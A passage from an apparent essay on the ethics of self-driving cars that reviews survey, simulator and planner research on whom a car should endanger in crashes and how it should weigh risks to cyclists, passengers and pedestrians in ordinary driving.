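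Several rules would treat the victims equally by ignoring gender. The car could choose at random, always stay on course, which kills the woman, or alternate between staying and swerving from one such crash to the next. Only random choice gives the woman and the man an equal chance in this crash. Saving as many lives as possible is also impartial, but it doesn't help when the choice is between one person and another.

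Some crashes need a combination of rules. In another example from the paper, a car is heading toward a mother and her child. If it swerves left, it kills only the child, and if it swerves right, it kills only the mother. A car that always stays on course kills both, and one that picks at random among the three options has a one in three chance of killing both. Saving the most lives requires the car to swerve, but either direction saves one person. The sensible program first discards the option that kills both people and then chooses at random between the other two.

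It is unclear what Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* gives a reason to doubt that they wanted a lottery. A car that chose at random between a large group and a small one would kill the large group about half the time, and almost nobody said they wanted to save fewer people. This isn't conclusive, since someone can think a lottery is fair without hoping for the worse result. The chapter also suggests that some people may prefer to leave the decision to experts, an option the survey didn't offer.

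Later researchers have decided for themselves what the third answer means. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how people reason in teams with an AI, offers a "treat equally" option and equates it with randomisation. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by offering the answers "Swerve", "Stay" and "Random".

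### Staying on course

Paulo and colleagues tested three of these rules on 102 people recruited online in November 2023. Each participant judged three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times. The first two answers always named a victim, and the third was an impartial rule: inaction, random choice or alternation. For example, the car could run over the doctor, run over the homeless person, or alternate between the two.

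Participants chose the impartial answer 68.1% of the time. They chose it more often when the rule was inaction (76.1%) than when it was random choice (67.0%) or alternation (61.1%). Their choices varied even more by dilemma than by rule. They chose impartiality in 89.5% of the answers about gender and 73.5% of those about status, but in only 41.2% of those about age, where they otherwise saved the child.

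Paulo and colleagues conclude that inaction is the most attractive rule, and they say this is because it involves no deliberate decision to kill someone. Their design supports a narrower conclusion, that inaction draws more people away from choosing a victim by personal characteristics than random choice does. No participant ever chose between inaction and random choice, because each question offered only one of the two rules. Since 76.1% and 67.0% add up to 143.1%, participants must have accepted both rules in at least 43% of cases, and nobody knows which they would have picked.

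In the Moral Machine, by contrast, staying on course had the smallest effect of all nine factors. The two findings could both be true if people care more about saving a child or several lives than about keeping the car on course, but are happy for it to stay on course when they want personal characteristics ignored. An earlier survey, described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, also gives some support for inaction. Its participants wanted cars to stay in their lane and make an emergency stop by default, even where this didn't produce the best outcome.

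### Leaving it to chance

People may dislike a lottery less than deliberate selection. De Freitas and Cikara (2021), in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*, found that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even when they didn't favour that group. Cars that chose their victims at random provoked less outrage. Paulo and colleagues think the participants valued randomness because it was the only impartial option they had, not for its own sake.

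Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested whether people would choose a lottery even when it might harm more people. In a German laboratory, students earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. Some of them then had to choose whether one other participant or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. When the decision was hypothetical, 18 of 52 deciders (34.6%) left it to the computer, compared with 23 of 50 (46%) when people really lost their money. Bodenschatz and colleagues infer that lotteries appeal more when the consequences are real, but with groups this small, an 11-point gap could easily be chance.

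The students might have used the computer to avoid a difficult decision, so the researchers asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the one who had used the lottery, and 45.8% to the one who had taken the money from a single person. This makes it more likely that many of the original students thought a lottery was right. Survey designers could use the same method to separate moral beliefs from preferences, which a relativistic car requires.

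In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, slightly more respondents preferred decisions based on ethical rules, yet they rated random decisions as the most just and morally right. Whether a car should choose at random in such cases therefore depends on whether engineers follow people's moral beliefs or their preferences.

Bodenschatz and colleagues also described to 389 Americans a crash in which an empty self-driving car must hit either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. Of these participants, 67.6% chose to kill the one, and 30.6% wanted the car to choose at random. So a large minority will accept a lottery even when told explicitly that it may kill more people, which weakens the chapter's doubt about what "equally" meant. However, participants couldn't choose to have the car stay on course, which some of the 30.6% might have preferred.

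The lottery got the most support when neither outcome was clearly better. Another 372 Americans considered an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two hospital patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of these respondents, 51.1% said the algorithm should choose at random. A crash in which the car must hit one person or another is more like this case than like a choice between one death and two.

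More recent experiments found broader support for lotteries. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026), in *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?*, report support for giving passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival, even when one person is on one side and many are on the other. The support remained when they changed the wording and when they offered probabilities other than 50:50.

### Which belief is dominant?

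Researchers have now asked whether a car should save a child or an elderly person in at least four formats.

| Answers on offer | Save the young | Save the elderly | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two victims only (Bigman and Gray, study 1) | 96.1% | 3.9% | not offered |
| "Treat equally" added (study 1) | 22.2% | 0.5% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering age (study 2) | 38.8% | about 0.1% | 61.1% |
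| A specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 58.8% | about 0% | 41.2% |

If a simple majority is enough, a relativistic car should save the child based on the first and last rows, and ignore age based on the second and third. If a two-thirds majority is required, only the first row still supports saving the child and only the second supports ignoring age. The third and fourth rows then show no dominant belief.

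The first two rows are the most reliable comparison because Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two versions at random, so the format alone changed the majority. The other rows also differ in who took part, and the last includes only 102 people. If each of them answered all three age questions the same way, the 95% interval for the share ignoring age runs from about 32% to 51%, so the data don't quite rule out a slight majority for impartiality.

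Still, the fall from 77.3% to 41.2% is consistent with people supporting equality in general but hesitating when they see a rule that could kill the child. Engineers have to program a specific rule, so the last format comes closest to their decision. A survey could improve on it by offering all the rules in one question, but that could split the vote. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want the car to ignore age, and 30 of them choose staying on course, 20 choose random choice and 10 choose alternation. If the other 40 choose saving the child, that rule comes first even though most people reject it. Researchers could avoid this by asking first whether age should count, and then which rule the car should use. But the first question is nearly the one that Bigman and Gray asked, and support for ignoring age fell by 16 points between their two wordings.

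## Answers from passengers, pedestrians, buyers and drivers in simulators

Moral Machine users viewed each crash from above, as observers rather than passengers or pedestrians. People who ride in a self-driving car, or cross the road ahead of one, have a stake in what it does, so their answers may express self-interest. If they have only a second or two to act, their answers may be only reflexes. Engineers who build a relativistic car have to separate self-interest and reflexes from moral belief.

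### Approving and buying

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), the article that the Moral Machine accompanied, was about self-interest. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys for it between June and November 2015, paying American respondents on Mechanical Turk 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also placed the most moral programming on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second survey, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

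Bonnefon and colleagues then asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some cases with a family member. Even with a relative on board, people rated sacrificing the passengers to save pedestrians as more moral than not, with an average somewhere between 54 and 66 out of 100. But when they imagined dying in the car with their relative, their median likelihood of buying one that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

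Another 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, based on how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for how likely they were to buy it. One that would swerve into a pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. So these respondents were willing to buy a car that would kill a pedestrian to save ten people, but less willing to buy one that would kill its passenger.

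Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. Governments often solve such problems by law, but in the fifth survey, respondents' average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

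A law that put people off self-driving cars could therefore lead to more deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that these cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. In a country with 33,000 road deaths a year, roughly the American figure at the time, that could save about 30,000 lives a year. If a casualty-minimising setting saved another 100 people a year, delaying the cars by one year would cancel 300 years of the setting's benefit.

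This gap is a bigger problem for a manufacturer than for a relativist. The same people gave different answers about morality and buying, so they can tell the two apart when a survey asks about both. But Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change, since they had measured them at the start of the public debate. They also assumed that people would buy the car, whereas Waymo's passengers buy only a ride.

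### Taking a side in the crash

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people's answers depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. They showed 807 Americans a Moral Machine-style picture of a car that had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian, and randomly assigned each person to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Half had five seconds to answer and the other half had thirty.

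People who imagined being the passenger chose to kill the pedestrian in 32.4% of their answers, compared with 30.7% for observers and 22.8% for people who imagined being the pedestrian. A clear majority in every role, including the passenger's, chose to kill the passenger instead. The difference between quick and slow answers was larger, with the pedestrian dying in 21.5% of the quick ones and 36.5% of the slow ones.

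In two further experiments, the car would hit a barrier and kill everyone inside unless it swerved into the pedestrian. The experiments differed only in whether the car carried one passenger or two. The table gives the share of people who chose to kill the pedestrian.

| Imagined role | One passenger, quick | One passenger, slow | Two passengers, quick | Two passengers, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
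| Pedestrian | 17.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 60.0% |
| Passenger | 22.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Observer | 22.4% | 29.1% | 26.4% | 42.2% |

When the car carried two passengers, a large majority of participants chose to save the pedestrian, but those given extra time split roughly evenly. The same happened when Frank and colleagues replaced the second passenger with a child. They explain this with a well-known theory in moral psychology that people who answer quickly follow a simple rule, here that cars must not hit pedestrians, while people who have time compare the number of lives.

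The 60% in the table is the only case in which most people imagining a role made a choice that most observers didn't. Self-interest can't explain it, because these people imagined being the pedestrian and most chose to die. With about 48 people in each group, the figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so the result may be due to chance.

The effect of time is also less certain than it looks. The survey software couldn't enforce the time limits, so Frank and colleagues dropped everyone in the five-second group who took more than seven seconds, and everyone in the thirty-second group who took less. This removed 198 of the 807 people in the first experiment. It also kept naturally fast deciders in the five-second group while removing them from the thirty-second group, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the kinds of people in them rather than from how long they had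 to think.

Small details of the picture mattered as much as the role. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front seat to the back, the share of participants answering as passengers who chose to kill the pedestrian rose from 18.4% to 44.9%, although the car had no steering wheel in either picture. The researchers suspect that people hold someone in the "driver's seat" responsible for the car. In another experiment, people were slightly more likely to spare a pedestrian crossing on red than one on a crosswalk. The Moral Machine's preference for lawful pedestrians would suggest the opposite, but the difference only just reached statistical significance.

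Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) found a stronger effect of role in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. They assigned 325 people, some of them recruited on a German campus, to the same three roles and showed them pictures of crashes between one passenger and one, two, five or ten pedestrians. A line under each picture reminded people of their role. People in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger role were the least willing. The test statistics imply an average gap of very roughly 25 to 30 percentage points between these two groups, if the overall share sacrificing the passenger was between 50% and 80%. But when the car could save several pedestrians, most people in every role wanted it to sacrifice the passenger.

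People might claim to be willing to die for five strangers because it sounds good. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a further experiment using indirect questioning, which is meant to let people answer honestly without revealing their individual choice. They found no sign that people chose self-sacrifice to look good. This also makes the moral answers in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys more credible, although people can sincerely misjudge what they would do.

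Self-interest may not fully explain the effect of role either. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) put 184 people into virtual reality as a car passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants watched a car make each of two manoeuvres and judged which was more acceptable. A second study used simpler animations. Across both studies, "pedestrians" preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than themselves, but they showed no such preference for saving themselves when the car would otherwise endanger other pedestrians. Purely selfish people would have saved themselves in both cases. Standing in the road may instead have made them notice a moral reason to put the occupants at risk, for example that the occupants chose to travel in the machine that creates the danger. The effect of role was also weaker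 for self-driving cars than for human drivers.

The format of the question can matter far more than the respondent's role. Only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved when asked whether a car should sacrifice its passenger for one pedestrian, while 69% of Frank and colleagues' observers chose the sacrifice when they had to pick one of two pictures under a time limit. Both groups were Americans surveyed online. This 46-point difference is more than four times the effect of role in Frank and colleagues' first experiment.

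### Steering instead of judging

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany thought that people should make these decisions in something like the situation itself. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), they used headsets to put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane. The driver could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact, while a rising tone marked the time left. The screen went black just before the collision.

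The obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each driver made nine decisions with four seconds to react and nine with one second. After excluding four drivers, Sütfeld and colleagues had 909 decisions for each time limit.

They used these decisions to estimate a "value of life" for every obstacle. If obstacle A has value a and obstacle B has value b, the model predicts that a driver will spare A with probability

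P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The full model also includes small corrections for the lane the car starts in and for any general preference for left or right. When drivers had four seconds to react, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the formula predicts that drivers would spare the boy 65.5% of the time. An engineer can use just 18 numbers, one for each of the 17 obstacles and one for the empty lane, to predict drivers' choices in all 153 possible pairings.

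When participants had four seconds to react, this model predicted 91.6% of their decisions correctly. A simpler model, with one value for each of five categories (an empty lane, objects, animals, single humans, and groups), predicted 91.2%. The simpler model gives a child and an old man the same value, so this experiment gives little support for distinguishing people by age. Many of the correct predictions were probably for easy decisions, such as sparing a person rather than an object.

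The model is also based on only about six decisions for each pairing. When drivers had to choose between a man and a woman, they hit the man in four of the five cases, although the model's predicted probability was 42%. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in ten, so these cases are too few to tell whether the model is wrong about men and women.

With one second to react, accuracy fell to 80.8%. Sütfeld and colleagues measured clear mistakes using cases where one lane was empty. Drivers hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of these cases when they had four seconds, and in 12.0% when they had one. The researchers concluded that people are poorly equipped to make moral decisions this quickly, and saw this as a reason to leave such decisions to an algorithm.

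Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, used a similar simulator to study more closely how drivers choose between people. They analysed the decisions of 189 drivers recruited at the university, the city hall and a vehicle inspection office. The drivers always had four seconds to decide. When one lane held one person and the other held two, four or six, they hit the single person 95.4% of the time.

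Age mattered much more here than in the earlier experiment. About 90% of drivers spared a child rather than an adult or an elderly man, and 72% spared an adult rather than an elderly man. Drivers also seemed to consider how badly a collision would hurt someone. The share who spared the child fell to 79% when the alternative was a kneeling man, whose head was level with the car.

Bergmann and colleagues put drivers on a simulated mountain road where they could avoid a group of people only by steering into a chasm. To spare two people, 52% of drivers sacrificed themselves. The share rose to 57% for three people, 63% for four and about 70% for five, six or seven. Of all the drivers, 39% sacrificed themselves every time, 20% never did, 17% switched to self-sacrifice once the group was large enough, and the rest followed no clear pattern. The 52% has a margin of error of about seven points either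 way, so it doesn't establish a majority. The 70% is a majority even at the low end of its margin.

In the last test, a group stood in the road and a single person stood on the pavement. Drivers mounted the pavement and hit that person 85% of the time to spare two people, and about 92% of the time to spare three or more. Although they saw and heard the car go over the kerb, their choices differed little from those made with two ordinary lanes. Drivers might protect a bystander more if they knew that the people in the road were there through their own carelessness, but nothing in the scene showed this.

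Neither simulator let people brake. Bergmann and colleagues' car travelled at 36 km/h, and its driver could see 55 metres ahead. A real driver at that speed could stop within 20 metres on a dry road, even after taking a second to react. The only consequence of driving into the chasm was a black screen. Bergmann and colleagues admit that real survival instincts were probably missing, but they suggest that this may have left more room for moral responses. They gave drivers no instructions about how to behave, so it is unclear whether the drivers did what they thought was right.

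### Keeling's two objections

Sütfeld and colleagues argued in 2017 that moral intuitions depend so heavily on context that engineers should base a car's decisions on human decisions in the same context. The philosopher Keeling rejects this argument for two reasons in a 2017 commentary that shares their paper's title, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*.

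Keeling first objects to Sütfeld and colleagues' claim that no "ground truth" in ethical intuitions holds in every context. He takes this to be particularism, the view that no set of general principles determines the right action in all situations. Psychologists can observe that people's intuitions vary, but that doesn't establish particularism, because some of those intuitions could be mistaken. Keeling says Sütfeld and colleagues need to give a further argument for it.

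Keeling's second objection applies even if particularism is true. We can't infer how cars ought to steer from how people do steer unless snap decisions somehow determine what is right, and Keeling sees no reason to believe that they do. A driver in a crash can't think clearly, while the designers of an algorithm can take their time, so people can reasonably expect better decisions from the designers. He would start from a developed moral theory such as utilitarianism or contractualism, even if the car later refined its decisions by machine learning.

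In their reply, *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) deny that they depend on particularism. They say their point was about measurement: anyone who wants to know people's intuitions about a crash should test them in conditions that resemble one. This answers the first objection, as long as they claim only to describe intuitions.

Their answer to the second is partly convincing. They argue that drivers with four seconds agreed too closely for their critical thinking to have broken down, and that the one-second results were qualitatively similar. But in their own 2017 paper they had stressed how much worse people did with one second. They are more convincing when they separate the model from the numbers in it. An engineer could take initial values from a simulator and then remove age from the model, or add a rule that overrides it. They also point out that moral theories conflict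 and are incomplete. A car following utilitarianism might hit a cyclist because she is wearing a helmet, and the theory includes no figures for comparing injuries.

A relativist of Pölzler's kind can answer part of the second objection in another way, because her view already connects people's beliefs to what a car ought to do. But a snap decision may not reflect those beliefs, since someone can swerve into a pedestrian and believe a moment later that it was wrong. Keeling's complaint about snap decisions therefore still applies to the relativist.

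### Do drivers choose what respondents choose?

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers and found that how closely people's actions in simulators match their questionnaire answers depends on the dilemma. A close match would at least confirm that people meant what they said. The match is poor when the dilemma is whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In one experiment described in the review, 20% of the people who read about this case found it acceptable to push him, but 70% of those in virtual reality did it.

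Choices made in driving simulators reportedly differ only minimally from choices made from text. The most direct evidence comes from *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019). In its first experiment, 85 people made choices both in a virtual three-dimensional street and from plain text. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to answer, while the others sat at a screen with no time limit. In a second experiment, 93 people used the headset, sometimes with only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to answer. In every version, participants spared children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%.

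There were two exceptions. In the second experiment, people spared the elderly more often in the three-dimensional street than in the text version, possibly because they had trouble telling the elderly figures from the other adults. Severe time pressure also weakened the effect of age, but a four-second limit produced much the same choices as unlimited time.

Each participant answered in both text and pictures, so the answers may have matched because people wanted to be consistent. A more important limitation is that both versions put the participant in control of a car. The experiment therefore shows that the medium hardly matters, but not that people steer the way they think a self-driving car should be programmed. Kallioinen and colleagues cite a study by Luzuriaga and colleagues that did compare driving with programming. People who programmed a self-driving car were more willing to endanger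 its occupants for the sake of pedestrians than people who drove in a simulator.

Self-sacrifice in simulators also varies widely. About 70% of Bergmann and colleagues' drivers steered into the chasm to save the largest groups, but in a study of 15 people in Pucci and Gagliardi's review, nobody sacrificed themselves. The review makes the evidence look a little more consistent than it is. It lists Bergmann and colleagues' experiment and one by Faulhaber and colleagues as separate studies, although both involved 189 drivers and Kallioinen and colleagues describe one paper as an elaboration of the other. It also credits the 2017 experiment with finding that people spare the young over the old, although taking age into account hadn't improved that experiment's predictions.

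The review's clearest example of a reflex comes from a study that gave 32 drivers two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% hit the one. When they could avoid hitting anyone, 62.5% did. The other 37.5% still hit the five, though presumably none of them believed that this was right.

Better simulators won't easily solve these problems. Pucci and Gagliardi discuss critics who complain that the 2017 drivers steered with a keyboard and had no idea why they were in the car. Some of these critics also hold that it is wrong to put people through an experience in a simulation that feels real if it would be wrong to do so in reality. On that principle, researchers couldn't ethically run a fully convincing simulation of killing a child.

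### Which answer is the moral belief?

Intentions to buy a car aren't moral beliefs, and people who have only one or two seconds to steer make too many mistakes for their choices to reveal what they believe is right. This is true even if "belief", which Pölzler leaves undefined, includes gut reactions. Choices made with four seconds to decide are more informative, but for crashes like these, a text questionnaire gives nearly the same results for much less money.

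Passengers' and pedestrians' answers are harder to dismiss, because the same person can be a passenger in the morning and a pedestrian at lunchtime. If her answer changes with her position, she probably doesn't have a settled belief about what the car should do. Kallioinen and colleagues mention a proposal by Martin and colleagues that people might resolve this conflict by considering the crash from both positions. A survey could ask respondents to do this before they answer.

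The judgment that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save five or more pedestrians is the strongest candidate for a moral belief of this kind. Most of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of it, as did most of Mayer and colleagues' participants in every role, and most of Bergmann and colleagues' drivers acted on it. The participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk and mostly young Germans, so they may not represent either country as a whole. For one passenger against one pedestrian, the American surveys conflict and show no dominant belief.

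*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* discusses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that people will never agree on moral principles, so society needs a compromise that most of them can accept. It answers that the public might well accept a solution based on moral principles. Bonnefon and colleagues' fifth survey gives a reason to doubt this. Its 376 respondents rated the morality of sacrificing a passenger at a median of 70 out of 100, but their average support for making the sacrifice compulsory was only between 33 and 46, even for a car that would save ten people.

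## Ordinary driving: small risks and minor rule-breaking

In the surveys and simulators described so far, a car can choose whom to hit. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that it should never try, because the least risky response when it can't stop in time is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line, whoever is in front of it. If she is right, engineers don't need to know whom people would save.

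Davnall's argument starts from the limited grip of tyres, which braking and steering both use up. A car that swerves can't brake as hard, so if it still hits something, it does so at a higher speed. If it needs more grip than the tyres have, it skids and may spin. Other people then can't predict where it will go, and its occupants may take the impact from the side. Davnall cites figures that put driver deaths in 30 mph crashes at 3% for frontal impacts and 25% for side impacts.

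Swerving leaves a car less grip for braking. As a rough example, suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. If it brakes in a straight line at once, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it uses 60% of its grip to steer, about 80% is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles, and it hits a bystander on the pavement at about 29 km/h. Swerving is clearly worse if there is one person in each place. If there are three people in the road and one on the pavement, swerving may do less harm despite the higher speed.

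Davnall replies that the car can't gather enough information to act on such cases. Its sensors detect a crowd from the side and may miss people standing at the back. They can't distinguish a frail person from a sturdy one, and people may jump into the path of the swerve. A high kerb or a loose surface could throw the car off course. Databases and body monitors could provide more information about the people nearby, but only by constantly invading everyone's privacy. This half of the argument concerns the sensors of 2019 and their foreseeable successors, so it is more likely to become outdated than the half about physics.

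She also limits her conclusion to crashes that involve a single vehicle. Braking may not be the safest response if a truck is coming straight at the car or another vehicle is following too closely, and she says only that an emergency stop is "good enough to be worth considering". Krügel's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describes a related argument by Himmelreich that a car with enough control to choose its victim can probably avoid the accident.

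Neither argument helps with ordinary driving. Before any emergency, a car has to choose how fast to pass a school and how much room to leave a cyclist, and each choice makes some people safer and others less safe. The car can't avoid these choices by braking whenever a collision is possible, because a collision is nearly always possible and the car would hardly move.

### What a manoeuvre costs

A planner, the software that chooses a car's path, can compare manoeuvres by giving each one a cost. For every person who could be hurt, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do and by a weight for that person, and then it adds up the results:

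cost = sum of (probability × harm × weight).

The car takes the manoeuvre with the lowest weighted risk. Engineers can estimate the probability and severity of each possible harm from crash data and physics. People's moral beliefs would influence how much weight each harm gets.

Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road. If it passes close, the cyclist's risk of death is 4 in a million and the car passenger's is 1 in a million. If it passes wide, it has to use the oncoming lane, and the cyclist's risk is 1 in a million and the passenger's is 5 in a million.

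| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Cost with equal weights | Cost if the cyclist counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Pass wide | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

If the cyclist's and passenger's risks have equal weight, the car passes close. If the cyclist has weight *w* and the passenger has weight 1, the total weighted risk is 4*w* + 1 for passing close and *w* + 5 for passing wide. Passing wide has the lower total when *w* is above 4/3. To program this car for a particular society, engineers need to know whether people there would give a cyclist's risk more than 4/3 the weight of a passenger's.

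The threshold depends on the risk estimates. If passing wide exposed the passenger to a risk of 7 in a million instead of 5, the car would pass wide only if the cyclist's weight exceeded 2. If the passenger's risk were only 3 in a million, the car would pass wide even with equal weights. So even if a survey measured the weight perfectly, the car could still do the wrong thing because someone had misjudged the risk from oncoming traffic.

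Developers have at least considered this kind of calculation. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (a paper with the same title as the dissertation), Krügel and Uhl (2024) describe patents from Google and later Waymo for a planner that multiplies the size of each risk by its probability and adds up the results. The patents don't specify who decides how bad each outcome is. Another Google patent covers a car's position within its lane. The car could move away from a truck to protect itself, even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other side, or it could leave more room for vulnerable road users. These patents don't show that any car on the road works this way.

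### A planner with weights on principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a complete planner of this kind, published with its code. At each moment, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and follows the acceptable path that scores best.

The planner's measure of harm runs from 0 to 1 and ignores age and gender. It depends on the sudden change in a person's speed in a collision, where the impact would occur, and whether the person has a vehicle around them. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The measure therefore already includes the cyclist's fragility.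 If people in a survey favour cyclists because they are fragile, and engineers turn that preference into a weight, the car will count the fragility twice.

Geisslinger and colleagues put their weights on moral principles and not on kinds of people. With a small misprint corrected, their formula for the cost of a path's risks is

J = w_B (J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M.

J_B is the average risk of everyone involved, J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and J_M is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R discounts the risks of people responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. It also slightly discounts the risks of anyone in a motor vehicle, because heavy vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

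In the cyclist example, the average risk is 2.5 in a million for the close pass and 3 in a million for the wide one. The gap between the cyclist's risk and the passenger's is 3 in a million for the close pass and 4 in a million for the wide one. Either manoeuvre could kill someone, so the worst harm is the same. The close pass therefore does better on both average risk and equality, even though the cyclist bears four fifths of the risk. Only the discount for responsibility can favour the wide pass. If average risk were the only other principle, the planner would pass wide only if it discounted the passenger's risk by more than a quarter, which is the same as giving the cyclist's risk a weight above 4/3. If equality counts as much as average risk, the discount would have to be more than three quarters.

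The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If a society set this at 3 in a million for any one person, both manoeuvres would exceed it, and the car would have to wait behind the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues use almost the same case to illustrate the limit.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenes. The selfish planner considered only the risk to its own car. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weights, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner, and the risks to the car itself were similar with both. In the simulated crashes, though, the two planners did about the same harm to other road users. The researchers attribute this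 to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

They leave the weights to a "social consensus", which they expect to differ between countries and cultures. But it would be hard to ask the public for these numbers directly. Most people have some idea of how much room to leave a cyclist, but few could say how much an equal distribution of risk should count against a lower average risk. Researchers would probably have to show people concrete manoeuvres and infer the weights from their responses.

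Engineers also have to decide whose estimate of the risk to use. A driver with a self-driving car in her blind spot doesn't know what it will do, so the risk is higher when estimated from her position than from the car's. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that estimates each risk from both positions and averages the two. Compared with a planner that used only the car's position, it raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% in 683 simulated scenes and lowered the risk for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that used only the other road users' positions did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose the equal weighting themselves, but a relativist would want to take this weighting from a survey too.

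### Where people would put the car

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a yellow self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles. Each person saw one of 29 versions and moved the yellow car left or right, in 99 small steps, to where they thought it should drive. The instructions said that a collision was very unlikely but became more likely the closer the car came to either vehicle, and that everyone involved in a collision would die. Red bars showed the risk on each side. The total risk of a collision was lowest in the middle.

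The sample matched the German population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and federal state, which makes it far more representative than the Moral Machine's. Krügel and Uhl removed people who failed either of two questions about the instructions, so the results leave out those who found the task confusing.

When each of the other cars had one passenger, people put the yellow car almost exactly in the middle on average. When one car had more passengers, they moved the yellow car away from it by about two steps for each extra passenger. With five people on one side and one on the other, this adds up to about nine steps. People accepted a slightly higher overall chance of a collision to make a collision with the fuller car less likely, so a planner that only minimised the number of collisions would not do what they wanted.

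It is harder to turn nine steps into a weight. Suppose each step towards a vehicle raises the risk of hitting it by 10% and lowers the risk on the other side by the same factor. Someone who counts every death equally would then move the car about eight steps away from the five passengers, close to the nine that participants chose. But if each step changes the risks by only 2%, the same person would move it about 41 steps, and moving it nine would mean treating five lives as worth about 1.4. Participants saw bars without numbers, so nobody knows how much they thought each step changed the risks.

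Like the Moral Machine's averages, the nine-step average could hide disagreement among participants. Half of them could have left the car in the middle while the other half moved it 18 steps.

Krügel and Uhl also tested how much room people give cyclists. With one person on each side, participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car passenger, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088). Participants moved closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the car on the other side rose. Every collision in the experiment was fatal, so any extra room for the cyclist can't reflect cyclists' greater fragility. Krügel and Uhl suggest that extra room could be justified because cyclists put others at less risk.

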